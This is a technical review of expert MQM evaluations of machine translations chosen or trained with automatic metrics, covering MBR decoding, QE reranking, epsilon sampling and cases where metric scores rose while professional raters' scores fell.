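# Expert MQM evaluations of machine translations optimized for automatic metrics

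## What is being compared, and how do expert raters score it?

Developers measure the quality of machine translation, the automatic translation of text from one language into another, either with a metric, a program that scores each translation, or with people who read and rate the output. Metrics can score millions of translations at little expense, so developers have also begun to use them to produce translations. A system can generate many candidate translations and keep the one with the best metric score, or a developer can train the system to earn better scores. Translations produced in either way are metric-optimized.

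Optimizing translations for a metric almost guarantees higher scores on that metric, even if the translations are no better. The most detailed evidence on whether they improve comes from studies that hired professional translators to mark errors using the Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM) scheme. These studies compare a model's ordinary output with its metric-optimized output, and often with a professional human translation, called a reference. The experts sometimes confirmed the metric's gains and sometimes contradicted them.

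### Ordinary decoding

A neural translation model writes its output one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step it takes the source sentence $x$ and the tokens written so far, and computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The probability of a whole translation $y$ is the product of the steps:

$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_t P(y_t \mid y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}, x)$$

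Researchers usually report the logarithm of this number, which is negative. The closer it is to zero, the more probable the translation.

Decoding is the procedure that turns these probabilities into one sentence. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at each step and never goes back, so it can miss the most probable sentence. Suppose one opening word has a probability of 0.6 and its best continuation has 0.3, while a second opening word has 0.4 and its best continuation has 0.9. Greedy decoding picks the first word and ends with a probability of 0.18, although the second would have led to 0.36. Beam search lowers this risk by extending several partial translations at each step and keeping only the most probable few. The number kept is usually small. *High Quality Rather than High Model Probability* (Freitag, Grangier and colleagues, 2021) used four, and *Quality-Aware Decoding for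 Neural Machine Translation* (2022) used five. Neither procedure is sure to find the most probable sentence, because there are far too many possible sentences to check.

Both procedures rely on the shaky assumption that a probable translation is a good one. Freitag and colleagues give a German example, *Der Ausbruch sei "mit Ansage" gekommen*, where the idiom means that people could see the outbreak coming. Beam search produced a word-for-word rendering, "The outbreak came 'with announcement'", with a log probability of −2.82. A human translator wrote "The outbreak occurred 'predictably'", which had a log probability of −18.1. If these are natural logarithms, the model gave the wrong version about four million times the probability of the right one. *Quality-Aware Decoding for Neural Machine Translation* also cites earlier findings that quality falls when the beam grows large and that the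 single most probable output is often an empty string, so beam search works partly because it fails to find the most probable output.

Sampling, a third way to generate text from the model, draws each token at random according to its probability, so repeated runs give different translations. A single sample is usually unremarkable, but a few hundred provide a varied pool of candidates to select from using a metric. A common variant, nucleus sampling, draws only from the smallest set of tokens whose combined probability passes a threshold, which excludes the strangest continuations.

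### Three families of metrics

The oldest metrics count overlap with a reference. BLEU measures how many of the output's runs of one to four words also occur in the reference, with a penalty for short output, and chrF does something similar with runs of characters. Both tend to give lower scores to correct translations that use different words from the reference. BLEURT, COMET and MetricX are neural networks trained on past human ratings; given a translation and a reference, they predict the rating a person would give. YiSi, which is used in some of the older experiments, compares numerical representations of words but is not trained on ratings. Quality estimation (QE) metrics, such as COMET-QE, CometKiwi and MetricX-QE, are also neural networks trained on ratings, but they need only the source and the translation. Juraska, Domhan and colleagues (2025), in *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval*, built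 a newer version of MetricX on the open-weights language model Gemma 3 and trained it to predict both expert MQM scores and scores from a cheaper human scale.

### Choosing among candidates with a metric

The ideal would be to pick the candidate with the highest expected metric score against all the translations that competent humans might write. Nobody has that distribution. Minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding puts the model's own distribution in its place, and lets sampled machine translations stand in for human references. These stand-ins are pseudo-references. With $H$ for the pool of sampled candidates and $u(h, y)$ for the score that the utility metric gives to candidate $h$ when $y$ serves as the reference, the rule is:

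$$h^{\text{MBR}} = \arg\max_{h \in H} \; \frac{1}{|H|} \sum_{y \in H} u(h, y)$$

Take the outbreak sentence again with three candidates. The scores in this table are invented; each row shows one candidate against each pseudo-reference.

| Candidate | against A | against B | against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: The outbreak came with announcement. | 1.00 | 0.62 | 0.48 | 0.70 |
| B: The outbreak came as predicted. | 0.66 | 1.00 | 0.74 | **0.80** |
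| C: The outbreak occurred predictably. | 0.46 | 0.74 | 1.00 | 0.73 |

MBR decoding returns B, which resembles both of the others. The formula does not include the model's probabilities, but they still affect the result because more probable translations are sampled more often. If the sampler had drawn A three times and B and C once each, A's average would have risen to 0.82 and B's would have fallen to 0.74, so MBR decoding would have returned A, the literal mistake. MBR decoding therefore selects a kind of consensus translation, and it depends on the model's samples being mostly sound.

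Three candidates took nine metric computations, and $N$ candidates take $N^2$. Freitag and colleagues used 1,000 samples per sentence, which meant a million BLEURT scores for every source sentence, a number they concede is impractical at scale. Using fewer pseudo-references than candidates reduces the work. When they kept all 1,000 candidates but only five pseudo-references for English to German, the count dropped to 5,000 and BLEURT still showed large gains over beam search.

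QE reranking is simpler. A QE metric $f$ scores each candidate against the source, and the highest score wins:

$$h^{\text{QE}} = \arg\max_{h \in H} \; f(x, h)$$

QE reranking takes $N$ computations instead of the $N^2$ needed for MBR decoding. If a QE metric gave A, B and C scores of 0.58, 0.77 and 0.81, reranking would return C after three computations. However, it doesn't compare the candidates with each other. A sample unrelated to the source will resemble few of the others, so MBR decoding gives it a lower score, whereas QE reranking relies on the QE metric alone to reject it.

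Several hybrids exist. *Quality-Aware Decoding for Neural Machine Translation* describes a tuned reranker, a form of metric ensemble that scores candidates by a weighted sum of several QE scores and the model's log probability. The weights are chosen to maximize a reference-based metric on separate data. In the same paper, a reranker also narrows the pool of candidates before MBR decoding. With one QE metric, cutting 200 candidates to 20 would take 200 computations for reranking and 400 for MBR decoding, compared with 40,000 for MBR decoding over the full pool.

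### Metrics as a training signal

All of this work happens each time someone wants a translation, but training can move it to an earlier stage. In one approach, developers run MBR decoding or QE reranking over a large set of source sentences and fine-tune the model on the selected outputs as if they were human translations. Greedy decoding or beam search can then produce similar output with less computation. Reinforcement learning uses the metric more directly, as a reward $R$. The model samples a translation, the metric scores it, and an update to the model's parameters $\theta$ makes high-scoring translations more probable, so that the expected reward $\mathbb{E}_{y \sim P_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}[R(x, y)]$ rises. Minimum risk training is an older, related method, which *Quality-Aware Decoding for Neural Machine Translation* describes as computationally demanding and unstable, often for modest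 gains. Newer variants learn from pairs of better and worse outputs. Direct Quality Optimization, in the *Proceedings of the Tenth Conference on Machine Translation*, uses a QE model instead of a human to judge which output is preferable.

### How experts score a translation under MQM

MQM came out of two European Union projects that ran from 2012 to 2018. It was a general framework that listed possible errors in a large hierarchy, and users would pick the ones they needed. In *Experts, Errors, and Context*, Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) turned it into a specific procedure for evaluating machine translation. Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2025) still call MQM the state of the art in human evaluation in *MQM Re-Annotation*.

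Raters are professional translators and native speakers of the target language. They see each segment (one or more sentences) beside its source, within the whole document, and do not know which system produced the translation. For each error, they highlight the exact span of words, then pick a category and a severity. Two mistranslated words in one sentence count as two errors, but when several errors fall on the same stretch of text, raters record only the worst. They mark at most five errors per segment, choosing the most severe if there are more, so that long segments don't dominate.

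The main error categories are accuracy (additions, omissions, mistranslations, untranslated text), fluency (such as grammar, spelling, punctuation and register), terminology, style, and locale convention, which covers the format of dates, names and currencies. Raters also assign each error a severity. A major error may confuse or mislead the reader because it changes the meaning significantly or appears in a prominent place. A reader would notice a minor error but not be misled by it. Raters can also log neutral remarks, such as a preference for another wording, which don't affect the score. If a segment is too garbled to identify separate errors, the rater marks the whole segment as a non-translation and logs no other errors in it.

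Raters give no overall score. A fixed table of weights turns their marks into a number:

| Severity | Category | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Major | Non-translation | 25 |
| Major | All others | 5 |
| Minor | Fluency/punctuation | 0.1 |
| Minor | All others | 1 |
| Neutral | All | 0 |

Freitag and colleagues chose the weight of 5 for major errors after testing weights from 1 to 10, with minor errors fixed at 1. A weight of 5 gave the best balance between ranking systems stably and telling them apart. Minor punctuation errors get 0.1 because they rarely affect meaning and software can easily correct them. A non-translation counts as five major errors, so segment scores run from 0 (perfect) to 25.

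An invented example shows how the score is calculated. The German source, *Die Ministerin hat den Vertrag gestern nicht unterschrieben, weil zwei Anlagen fehlten*, means "The minister did not sign the contract yesterday because two annexes were missing." The machine translation is "The minister has signed the contract yesterday, because two attachments were missing." A rater might mark the translation as follows.

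1. The word "not" is gone and the sentence now states the opposite. The rater highlights *nicht* in the source and marks an accuracy/omission error, major: 5 points.
2. "Has signed" does not go with "yesterday" in English. Fluency/grammar, minor: 1 point.
3. A contract has annexes, where an email has attachments. Terminology, minor: 1 point.
4. The comma before "because" follows German rules. Fluency/punctuation, minor: 0.1 points.

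The total is 7.1. Suppose a second rater accepts "attachments" and doesn't mark the comma, for a total of 6.0, and a third leaves only the comma unmarked, for 7.0. The segment's score is the average of the three, 6.7. A system's score is the average over all its segments, so a score of 1 is equivalent to one minor error per segment and a score of 5 to one major error per segment. For the 2020 English-to-German test at WMT, the annual Conference on Machine Translation, Freitag and colleagues measured 0.75 and 0.91 for two ordinary human translations and 2.02 for the best machine system. For Chinese to English, a harder pair, the human translations scored 3.43 and 3.62 and the best machine system 5.03. Scores from different language pairs are not directly comparable.

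The weights determine how much each type of error affects the MQM score. In those 2020 ratings, systems ranked by major errors alone, or by accuracy errors alone, came out in almost the same order as under the full MQM score. An optimized system that drops fewer words but reads more stiffly can therefore score much better.

Professional raters are particularly useful here because optimizing a learned metric can make translations less literal, and raters who reward literal translation might mistake that for a fault. The same study included a human translation that linguists had paraphrased as heavily as they could, so it was correct but far from literal. It ranked last of ten in the standard WMT ratings, which came from a mix of researchers and translators. Professional translators ranked it third, above every machine system, both under MQM and on a simple scale. MQM also requires raters to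 mark the words that are wrong, which makes it harder to penalize a translation merely for being unusual.

Not every study uses these weights. *Quality-Aware Decoding for Neural Machine Translation* adds a third severity, critical, and assigns 1, 5 and 10 points to minor, major and critical errors, regardless of category. Higher scores are better in its results, and the best are close to 100. These scores and those on the 0-to-25 scale are different quantities, though both are called MQM.

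### Cheaper human scales

Expert annotation is slow and costly, and many experiments use it only for their main result. Freitag and colleagues used the professional scalar quality metric (pSQM) for side experiments in their MBR study. Professional translators see the document and rate each segment from 0 (no meaning preserved) to 6 (perfect meaning and grammar), without marking errors. In the 2020 ratings, pSQM ranked whole systems much as MQM did. Agreement on individual segments was only moderate, with a rank correlation of about 0.5, so pSQM is less reliable for comparing two versions of a system that are close in quality. *Quality-Aware Decoding for Neural Machine Translation* uses a scale from 1 (no overlap in meaning) to 5 (a perfect translation).

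Error span annotation (ESA) lies between these ratings and MQM. The rater highlights errors, labels each one minor or major without categorizing it, and then scores the segment from 0 to 100. Systems are normally ranked by that score, and the highlighting is meant to make the rater look carefully first. *Error Span Annotation* (Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues, 2024) tested ESA on 12 English-to-German systems and a human reference, using bilingual speakers and translators instead of MQM specialists. ESA put 94.9% of system pairs in the same order as WMT's own MQM ratings. A new round of MQM achieved the same agreement but took longer. WMT has since made ESA its default. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports that only two language pairs in that year's human evaluation used MQM.

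For 2026, WMT (2026) announced a contrastive form of ESA, which shows several translations of the same document side by side. *Contrastive ESA* (Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues, 2026) also replaces the free choice of a number with steps of five and describes each score band in writing. For example, 85 to 100 means that the translation conveys the complete meaning in natural language. Showing three translations at once cut the time per segment from 77.8 to 53.7 seconds.

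In *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation*, Popov, Negodin and colleagues (2026) argue that MQM's two severity levels are too coarse for today's systems and that its single score hides trade-offs. Their professional linguists graded severity in five steps and scored accuracy and fluency separately. For English to Russian, they concluded that the best systems may have passed human translators in accuracy while still trailing them in fluency. A single MQM score would hide this difference, and it could also hide cases where optimization improves one and harms the other.

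### Why the optimized metric cannot measure the result

Expert ratings cost much more than metric scores, but they are needed because selecting translations by a metric favors translations whose scores are too high as well as those that are better. Each score can be treated as the translation's real quality plus an error. If a hundred candidates are equally good, and their errors are independent and normally distributed with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one point, the candidate with the highest score has an average error of about 2.5 points. With a thousand candidates, the average is about 3.2 points. This excess is metric bias. Real candidates do differ in quality, so choosing the top score usually captures some real improvement and some error, and the score alone is not enough to separate the two.

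Averaging over pseudo-references does not remove the problem in MBR decoding, because some of the metric's errors are systematic. If a metric hardly reacts to a wrong number, it will score the translation too high against every pseudo-reference. Freitag and colleagues also warned that the translations MBR decoding selects may be unlike anything the metric was designed to score, so its record on ordinary output is weak evidence of how well it scores them. Training on a metric repeats this optimization over many updates and can shift the model toward whatever kind of text the metric overrates.

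Scoring the translations with a different metric is only a partial remedy, because learned metrics often share training ratings or an underlying language model, and so tend to share errors. *Adding Chocolate to MINT* (Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues, 2025) calls this problem metric interference and found that it strongly distorts scores for individual translations, even on metrics that were not optimized directly. Careful experimenters therefore combine precautions. For example, *Investigating Test-Time Scaling with Reranking for Machine Translation* (2025) uses one version of CometKiwi only to choose translations, evaluates them with five other metrics, and adds human ESA ratings for English to Japanese.

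Competitions face a harder version of this problem because the organizers do not control what entrants optimize. For WMT25 they included GEMBA-ESA, which prompts a large language model to rate translations, partly to reduce the advantage of systems that rerank their output. Kocmi and colleagues report in the WMT25 findings that some teams had used GEMBA-ESA itself as a reward model. The organizers had already warned, in the *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025), that their automatic scores might favor entries with QE reranking or MBR decoding, and that the human ranking would replace them. In its plans for the next translation task, WMT (2026) dropped the preliminary automatic ranking and promised that people would evaluate every system except obviously broken ones.

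## Did experts prefer minimum Bayes risk decoding to beam search?

Experts usually preferred minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding to beam search for the dedicated translation models of 2021 to 2023 when the utility metric was BLEURT. Freitag and colleagues were the first to use neural metrics for MBR decoding, and they had professional translators score the output under MQM. Translations selected with BLEURT received better scores than beam search output from the same model. Selecting with BLEU, chrF or YiSi brought little or no benefit. When the researchers repeated the BLEURT experiment with a weaker model, professional translators rated its MBR output well below its beam search output.

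### The first experiment

The researchers trained English to German and German to English models on about 57 million sentence pairs. The models had 375 million parameters and used "transformer-big", a standard configuration of the transformer, the neural network architecture behind most modern translation systems. The researchers left out label smoothing, a common technique that spreads a little probability over the whole vocabulary and would have made the samples noisier. Leaving it out lowered the BLEU score by about 0.5 points, so the beam search baseline was slightly weaker than it could have been.

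The test set was newstest2021, the news articles from WMT's 2021 competition. For every source sentence, the researchers drew 1,000 samples directly from the model's distribution and used them as both candidates and pseudo-references. They ran MBR decoding over this pool once each with sentence-level BLEU, chrF, YiSi, BLEURT v0.1 and BLEURT v0.2. BLEURT v0.1 was trained on WMT's human ratings from 2015 to 2018. For v0.2, its developers added the 2019 ratings and some artificial examples, including random pairs of unrelated sentences. The artificial examples were meant to improve its scoring of very bad translations, which are common among raw samples.

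Nine professional translators, four for English to German and five for German to English, then marked the errors in all five MBR outputs, the beam search output and a human translation. The table gives English-to-German results except in its last column. The second column shows how much each metric's score, computed against a human reference, rose when MBR optimized that metric.

| Output | Optimized metric, beam search → MBR | BLEU | Log probability | MQM | MQM, German to English |
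|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | – | 34.3 | −11.5 | 2.030 | 0.345 |
| MBR with BLEU | 34.2 → 34.8 | 34.7 | −11.2 | 1.855 | 0.323 |
| MBR with chrF | 62.5 → 64.1 | 34.2 | −13.2 | 2.139 | 0.380 |
| MBR with YiSi | 85.3 → 86.0 | 34.2 | −11.4 | 2.445 | 0.307 |
| MBR with BLEURT v0.1 | 26.8 → 50.0 | 29.2 | −18.7 | **1.571** | 0.302 |
| MBR with BLEURT v0.2 | 71.6 → 79.0 | 25.4 | −24.4 | 1.661 | **0.272** |

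Optimizing for each of the five metrics raised that metric's score, but for English to German, the translators found clear improvement only in the two BLEURT runs, which had 23% and 18% fewer error points than beam search. Both differences were statistically significant at the 0.001 level, but the smaller improvement with BLEU was not. The chrF output scored slightly worse than beam search, and the YiSi output scored about 20% worse.

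Beam search left little room for improvement in German to English, where it scored 0.345, equivalent to one minor error in every three segments. BLEURT v0.2 again did better, by 0.073 points, or one minor error in about fourteen segments, but the difference was not significant. YiSi, the worst choice for English to German, came third of the six here, so the experiment provides little evidence about how the overlap-based metrics rank among themselves.

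### Which errors disappeared

Freitag and colleagues counted the major errors in beam search output and in output selected with BLEURT v0.2, and published the categories in which the counts differed.

| Major errors | English to German, beam search → MBR | German to English, beam search → MBR |
|---|---|---|
| Terminology inappropriate for the context | 151 → 98 | 7 → 6 |
| Mistranslation | 70 → 58 | 33 → 23 |
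| Awkward style | 66 → 46 | 10 → 5 |
| Omission | 18 → 7 | 0 → 0 |

For English to German, there were 96 fewer major errors across the four categories. Of these, 73 concerned terminology or awkward style, and 23 were mistranslations or omissions. Most of the improvement therefore came from choosing words and phrasing that suited the context. Omissions fell by the largest proportion, about 60%, though from a small base. The consensus rule may explain part of that drop, since when one sample omits words, most of the others will contain them.

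Mistranslations fell by only 17%, perhaps because a mistake that dominates the samples, like the literal rendering of *mit Ansage*, also dominates the pseudo-references.

### Why the better translations were less probable and scored lower on BLEU

The translations that experts preferred scored worse on two traditional measures. For English to German, the average log probability fell from −11.5 with beam search to −24.4 with minimum Bayes risk decoding using BLEURT v0.2. If the logarithms are natural, the model assigned these translations a probability about 400,000 times lower than that of its beam search output. BLEU fell by 8.9 points, enough that many developers would have concluded the system was broken.

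Both results follow from how the metrics score synonyms. Suppose that half of the sampled translations use "begin", 30% use "start" and 20% use "commence". If the utility metric measures overlap, "begin" gets the highest average score because it matches the most pseudo-references. The most common wording among the samples is also the most probable under the model, so MBR decoding with BLEU produces translations close to those from beam search. BLEURT can give all three words nearly the maximum score, so the choice between candidates depends more on the rest of the sentence. A candidate with unusual wording can then be chosen if it conveys the meaning well.

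Freitag and colleagues measured how much the wording changed by computing BLEU between pairs of machine outputs, where a higher score means more similar wording, not better quality. Compared with the beam search output, the MBR output selected with BLEU scored 77.0, while the one selected with BLEURT v0.2 scored only 39.8. Three other teams' WMT 2021 systems scored between 54 and 62 against the beam search output, so MBR decoding with BLEURT changed the wording more than switching to any of those systems would have.

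A second professional translation of the English test set also had a low BLEU score (31.5, below beam search), although the raters found far fewer errors in it. When the researchers shrank the candidate pool, keeping a random subset gave higher BLEURT scores than keeping the most probable candidates.

### Three ways for MBR decoding to fail

Freitag and colleagues listed three pitfalls in advance. The model may be too weak for its samples to replace human translations. The utility metric, designed for good human references, may be unreliable when the reference is a poor machine translation. The metric may also overrate the selected translation, even when comparing it with a human reference.

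Human references are enough to check for the first two problems, and every optimized metric's score rose against the human reference too. If the samples had been too poor, or the metric had not worked with them as references, a candidate with a high average score against the pseudo-references would have had no particular advantage when scored against a human translation.

In a further experiment, the researchers used one of the two human translations of each English source sentence to pick the candidate with the highest BLEURT v0.2 score, then scored that candidate against the other translation. It received 0.774, while the candidate chosen by MBR decoding received 0.789 against the same translation. By BLEURT's measure, comparing candidates with a thousand machine samples worked better than comparing them with one professional translation, presumably because a single translator's word choices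 are partly arbitrary. The researchers also ranked the 1,000 candidates for each sentence by their BLEURT score against a human reference. The median rank of the MBR choice was 8, compared with 181 for beam search.

All of this evidence relies on BLEURT, so it can't rule out the third pitfall. The researchers needed the MQM ratings to do that, and those ratings supported BLEURT and contradicted chrF and YiSi for English to German.

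### The weak-model test

The researchers trained a smaller model, with 93 million parameters, to see how much the result depended on model quality. They used it to repeat the English-to-German comparison between beam search and MBR decoding with BLEURT v0.2. Three professional translators rated the output on the cheaper pSQM scale, where 6 is perfect.

| Model | Decoding | BLEU | BLEURT v0.2 | pSQM (higher is better) |
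|---|---|---|---|---|
| 375 million parameters | Beam search | 34.3 | 71.6 | 4.47 |
| 375 million parameters | MBR with BLEURT v0.2 | 25.4 | 79.0 | 4.67 |
| 93 million parameters | Beam search | 32.2 | 69.7 | 4.31 |
| 93 million parameters | MBR with BLEURT v0.2 | 21.8 | 70.5 | 3.55 |

With the smaller model, MBR decoding still raised BLEURT by 0.8 points, but the experts' rating fell by 0.76 points on a seven-level scale. This drop was nearly four times as large as the rating's improvement with the larger model. The experts rated the two models' beam search translations similarly, at 4.47 and 4.31. The smaller model could still produce a decent translation when it followed its most probable path, but its random samples were apparently not good enough for MBR decoding.

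A developer would not have had a clear warning from either metric. BLEURT rose with both models, and BLEU fell by similar amounts (8.9 and 10.4 points). The only hint was that BLEURT rose much less with the smaller model, which Freitag and colleagues regarded as an early sign of trouble.

They then mixed the two models' samples to find out whether the quality of the candidates or of the pseudo-references mattered more. BLEURT reached 76.2 with candidates from the larger model and pseudo-references from the smaller one, and 73.0 with the roles reversed. Poor candidates thus lowered the score more than poor pseudo-references did, though both mixtures fell short of the 79.0 that the larger model achieved alone. Nobody rated the mixed outputs, so this part of the explanation depends on BLEURT, whose scores for the smaller model had been misleading.

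Later work supports the idea that samples must resemble human translations. In *On the True Distribution Approximation of Minimum Bayes-Risk Decoding*, Ohashi, Honda and colleagues (2024) varied how they drew the pseudo-references while drawing candidates the same way each time. They used anomaly detection, which spots outliers, to measure how far a human translation lay from each set of pseudo-references. MBR decoding performed better when the human translation stood out less, with rank correlations between 0.83 and 1.00 for one of their better measures. However, the correlations are based on only a handful of sampling setups, and they judged performance by COMET, which was also their utility metric.

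The weak-model test also matters for interpreting newer studies that lack human ratings. Soetedjo, Sakai and colleagues (2026), in *Overfitting Mitigation via Singular Value Decomposition in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, applied MBR decoding to M2M100, a multilingual model with 418 million parameters. For English to German, using BLEURT as the utility metric raised BLEURT by 7.4 points and lowered BLEU by 1.4. COMET, which was not the utility metric in that run, rose by 2.0 points. They interpret this kind of divergence between BLEURT and BLEU as overfitting to the utility metric. They may be right, but the divergence does not show whether the translations got better or worse, because BLEU fell much further in the 2021 experiment that the experts judged a success.

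### Epsilon sampling

If MBR decoding depends on good samples, a better sampling method should improve it. Freitag, Ghorbani and Fernandes (2023) tested this in *Epsilon Sampling Rocks*, using a larger experiment that also served as a replication of the first.

Sampling directly from the model can produce tokens that have nothing to do with the source, because the model gives some probability to every token in its vocabulary of 32,000. At one step in an English-to-German sentence, only five tokens had a probability of at least 0.02, and the correct one was second, with 0.193. The remaining tokens were individually negligible but had a combined probability of 0.214, so a sampler would choose one of them about one time in five. Even if improbable tokens held only 2% of the probability at each step, about 45% of 30-token samples would contain at least one.

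Older methods cut off this tail imperfectly. Top-k sampling keeps a fixed number of tokens, such as the ten most probable. Ten is too many when the model gives one word nearly all the probability, and may be too few when many words would fit. Nucleus sampling can include hundreds of improbable tokens when the tail is long. In one example, it took almost 400 tokens to reach a combined probability of 0.9.

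Epsilon sampling sets a minimum for each token instead. If $p(v)$ is the model's probability for token $v$ at the current step, the sampler draws from:

$$p_\epsilon(v) = \begin{cases} \dfrac{p(v)}{\sum_{w:\, p(w) \ge \epsilon} p(w)} & \text{if } p(v) \ge \epsilon \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Suppose four tokens have probabilities of 0.55, 0.25, 0.12 and 0.03, and the rest of the vocabulary shares the remaining 0.05, with each token below 0.02. A threshold of $\epsilon = 0.02$ keeps only the first four tokens, and dividing by their total of 0.95 raises their probabilities to about 0.58, 0.26, 0.13 and 0.03. If the model had given one token a probability of 0.99, the threshold would have kept only that token. The number of tokens kept therefore depends on how concentrated the model's probabilities are.

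The rule comes from *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing* (2022), which combined it with a second condition that relaxes the threshold when the model is very uncertain. The paper argued that a fixed minimum is too strict for open-ended writing, where a story that starts with "The" could continue in thousands of reasonable ways, each improbable. In 2023 Freitag and colleagues answered that translation is different because the source sentence limits the number of reasonable continuations. They could therefore use a threshold of 0.02, much higher than the typical value of about 0.0009 given in the 2022 paper.

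In all of the published examples, every major error that raters marked contained at least one token to which the model had given a probability below the threshold, which may explain why the threshold removes errors. One German source sentence says that a security service monitors the curfew (*Ausgehverbot*). MBR decoding over top-k samples selected "A security guard keeps watch over the area", and over nucleus samples it selected the same sentence with "premises" instead of "area". The raters marked "area" and "premises" as major errors, and the model had given both words a probability below 0.02. Epsilon sampling excludes such words, so it could not have produced either sentence. MBR decoding over its samples selected "A security guard supervises the curfew."

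These few selected examples don't show how often correct words also fall below 0.02. Some certainly do, since human translators often choose words to which a model assigns low probability. The threshold must therefore also remove some good translations, and the gain comes from removing more bad ones.

Cutting improbable tokens is compatible with the earlier finding that experts preferred less probable translations, because a sentence can have a low overall probability without containing any very improbable token. Thirty tokens with a probability of 0.5 each give a log probability of about −21, far below the beam search average, yet each token easily passes the threshold. Such a sentence results from many reasonable choices between alternatives, whereas a single token with a probability of 0.0001 is more likely to be a mistake. With epsilon sampling, the selected English-to-German translations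 had an average log probability of −10.8, still well below the −5.4 of beam search.

### The replication in four language directions

The 2023 experiment used larger models (581 million parameters) and far more training data (625 million examples for English and German, and 1.32 billion for English and Chinese). The test set was again newstest2021. The researchers drew 1,024 samples per sentence and used BLEURT as the utility metric. They chose the sampling settings by BLEURT score on English to German alone, then applied them to the other three directions without tuning them for each one. Professional translators again scored the output under MQM, with the same weights as before.

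The experts gave MBR decoding a better score than beam search in all four directions, whichever of the six final sampling settings supplied the candidates. Epsilon sampling with a threshold of 0.02 and no other adjustment to the probabilities did best. Its results against beam search were:

| Direction | Raters | BLEURT, beam search → MBR | MQM, beam search → MBR | Change in error points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
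| English to German | 7 | 74.4 → 78.6 | 1.36 → 1.04 | −24% |
| English to Chinese | 4 | 61.9 → 67.2 | 4.77 → 3.61 | −24% |
| German to English | 5 | 74.5 → 76.1 | 1.43 → 1.07 | −25% |
| Chinese to English | 4 | 65.8 → 70.2 | 3.61 → 3.02 | −16% |

All four differences were significant at the 0.001 level, including German to English, where the first experiment had been inconclusive. English to Chinese improved by 1.16 points, which is equivalent to more than one minor error per segment. BLEU again did not reflect these improvements. It fell by 2.4 points for English to German and 1.6 for German to English, and did not change for English to Chinese.

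BLEURT correctly indicated an improvement over beam search every time, but the size of its gain was a poor guide to the size of the improvement. Its smallest gain, 1.6 points for German to English, came with the largest proportional drop in errors, while a gain of 4.4 points for Chinese to English came with the smallest drop. Within epsilon sampling, a more random setting raised BLEURT further in most translation directions while the experts' scores got worse.

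The MQM scores of the two experiments are not directly comparable. For German to English, beam search scored 0.345 in the first experiment and 1.43 in the second on the same test set, although the second experiment's model was larger and had a higher BLEU score. The two panels of raters evidently differed in strictness. Comparisons within each experiment are more reliable because the same panel rated both kinds of output.

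### Whether the result carries over to later models

Across the two experiments, experts scored BLEURT-based MBR decoding higher than beam search in all six comparisons, five of them significantly. This is strong evidence that experts preferred MBR decoding for news translated by well-trained, dedicated translation models of that period. The evidence is limited, though, because both experiments came from Google researchers with the same lead author and used the same year's test set and the same family of utility metrics. MBR decoding also required a lot of computation, and in 2023 Freitag and colleagues themselves called it impractical for most uses.

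*Noisy-Channel Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) still drew its candidates by epsilon sampling with a threshold of 0.02, but it used M2M100, which is smaller than the 2023 models, and evaluated the output only with automatic metrics.

For stronger models, the experiments suggest two opposing effects. Better models should produce better samples, which the weak-model test showed to be essential. But they also make fewer mistakes under ordinary decoding, so MBR decoding has less to correct, while the utility metric's own errors remain. The gain could shrink or become a loss. Most of the major errors that disappeared for English to German involved terminology and style, and large language models already write fluently without help from a metric, which is another reason to doubt that they would gain as much. Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag (2024), in *Mitigating Metric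 Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, suggest a similar explanation for why selecting with a single metric generally failed to improve on greedy decoding for Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro, although their raters did not assess MBR decoding with BLEURT.

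## What happened when a metric reranked candidates without a reference?

In the earliest expert tests, letting a single QE metric choose the translation usually gave worse results than ordinary beam search. Two research groups tried this with COMET-QE, one of the best QE metrics of its time, and found that scores from that family of metrics rose while the translators' ratings fell. One group also built a reranker that combined four QE metrics with the translation model's own probability. Its translations scored higher than beam search's under MQM in both language pairs, but the difference was significant only for English to Russian.

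### COMET-QE on a thousand raw samples

Freitag and colleagues added a QE test to their first MBR experiment because QE reranking needs far less computation than MBR decoding. For each English sentence, they took the same 1,000 sampled German translations and picked the one that COMET-QE-20 or COMET-QE-21 scored highest. These were the best QE metrics in WMT's two latest metric competitions. Three professional translators rated the results on the pSQM scale, where 6 is perfect.

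| Output | COMET-QE-20 | COMET-QE-21 | BLEU | pSQM (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 36.0 | 10.9 | 34.3 | 4.47 |
| MBR with BLEURT v0.2 | 43.4 | 10.8 | 25.4 | **4.67** |
| Reranked with COMET-QE-20 | **60.6** | 11.9 | 20.1 | 4.05 |
| Reranked with COMET-QE-21 | 43.5 | **12.8** | 15.2 | 3.44 |

Both reranked outputs beat beam search and MBR decoding on both QE metrics. The translators rated the COMET-QE-20 output 0.42 points worse than beam search, and the output from the newer COMET-QE-21 1.03 points worse. The COMET-QE-20 selections scored 60.6 on that metric and a professional human translation scored 39.7, which suggests how far selection had inflated the score. BLEURT had risen for the MBR output but fell below its beam search level for the reranked outputs, so a reference-based metric would have exposed the failure.

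When the researchers read the reranked translations, they found crucial errors and some sentences that had nothing to do with the source. They suggested the candidate pool as a possible cause, since raw samples include some text that is partly or entirely unrelated to the source. If one sample in 200 were unrelated text that the QE metric overrated, a pool of 1,000 would contain about five, and only one would need to get the top score for the reranker to choose it. QE reranking lacks the comparison between candidates that Freitag and colleagues called the safety mechanism of MBR decoding.

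### Four ranking methods

Fernandes, Farinhas and colleagues ran a broader comparison in *Quality-Aware Decoding for Neural Machine Translation*, with much cleaner candidates. For news, they used large English-to-German and English-to-Russian models from the winning entries in WMT's 2019 competition. They drew candidates by nucleus sampling with a threshold of 0.6. For transcribed talks, they trained small English-to-German and English-to-French models on little more than 200,000 sentence pairs each, and took the candidates from beam search. They then compared four ways of choosing:

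- Fixed reranking picked the candidate with the highest COMET-QE score.
- Tuned reranking combined four QE scores (from COMET-QE, TransQuest, MBART-QE and OpenKiwi-MQM) with the model's log probability, using weights tuned to maximize COMET.
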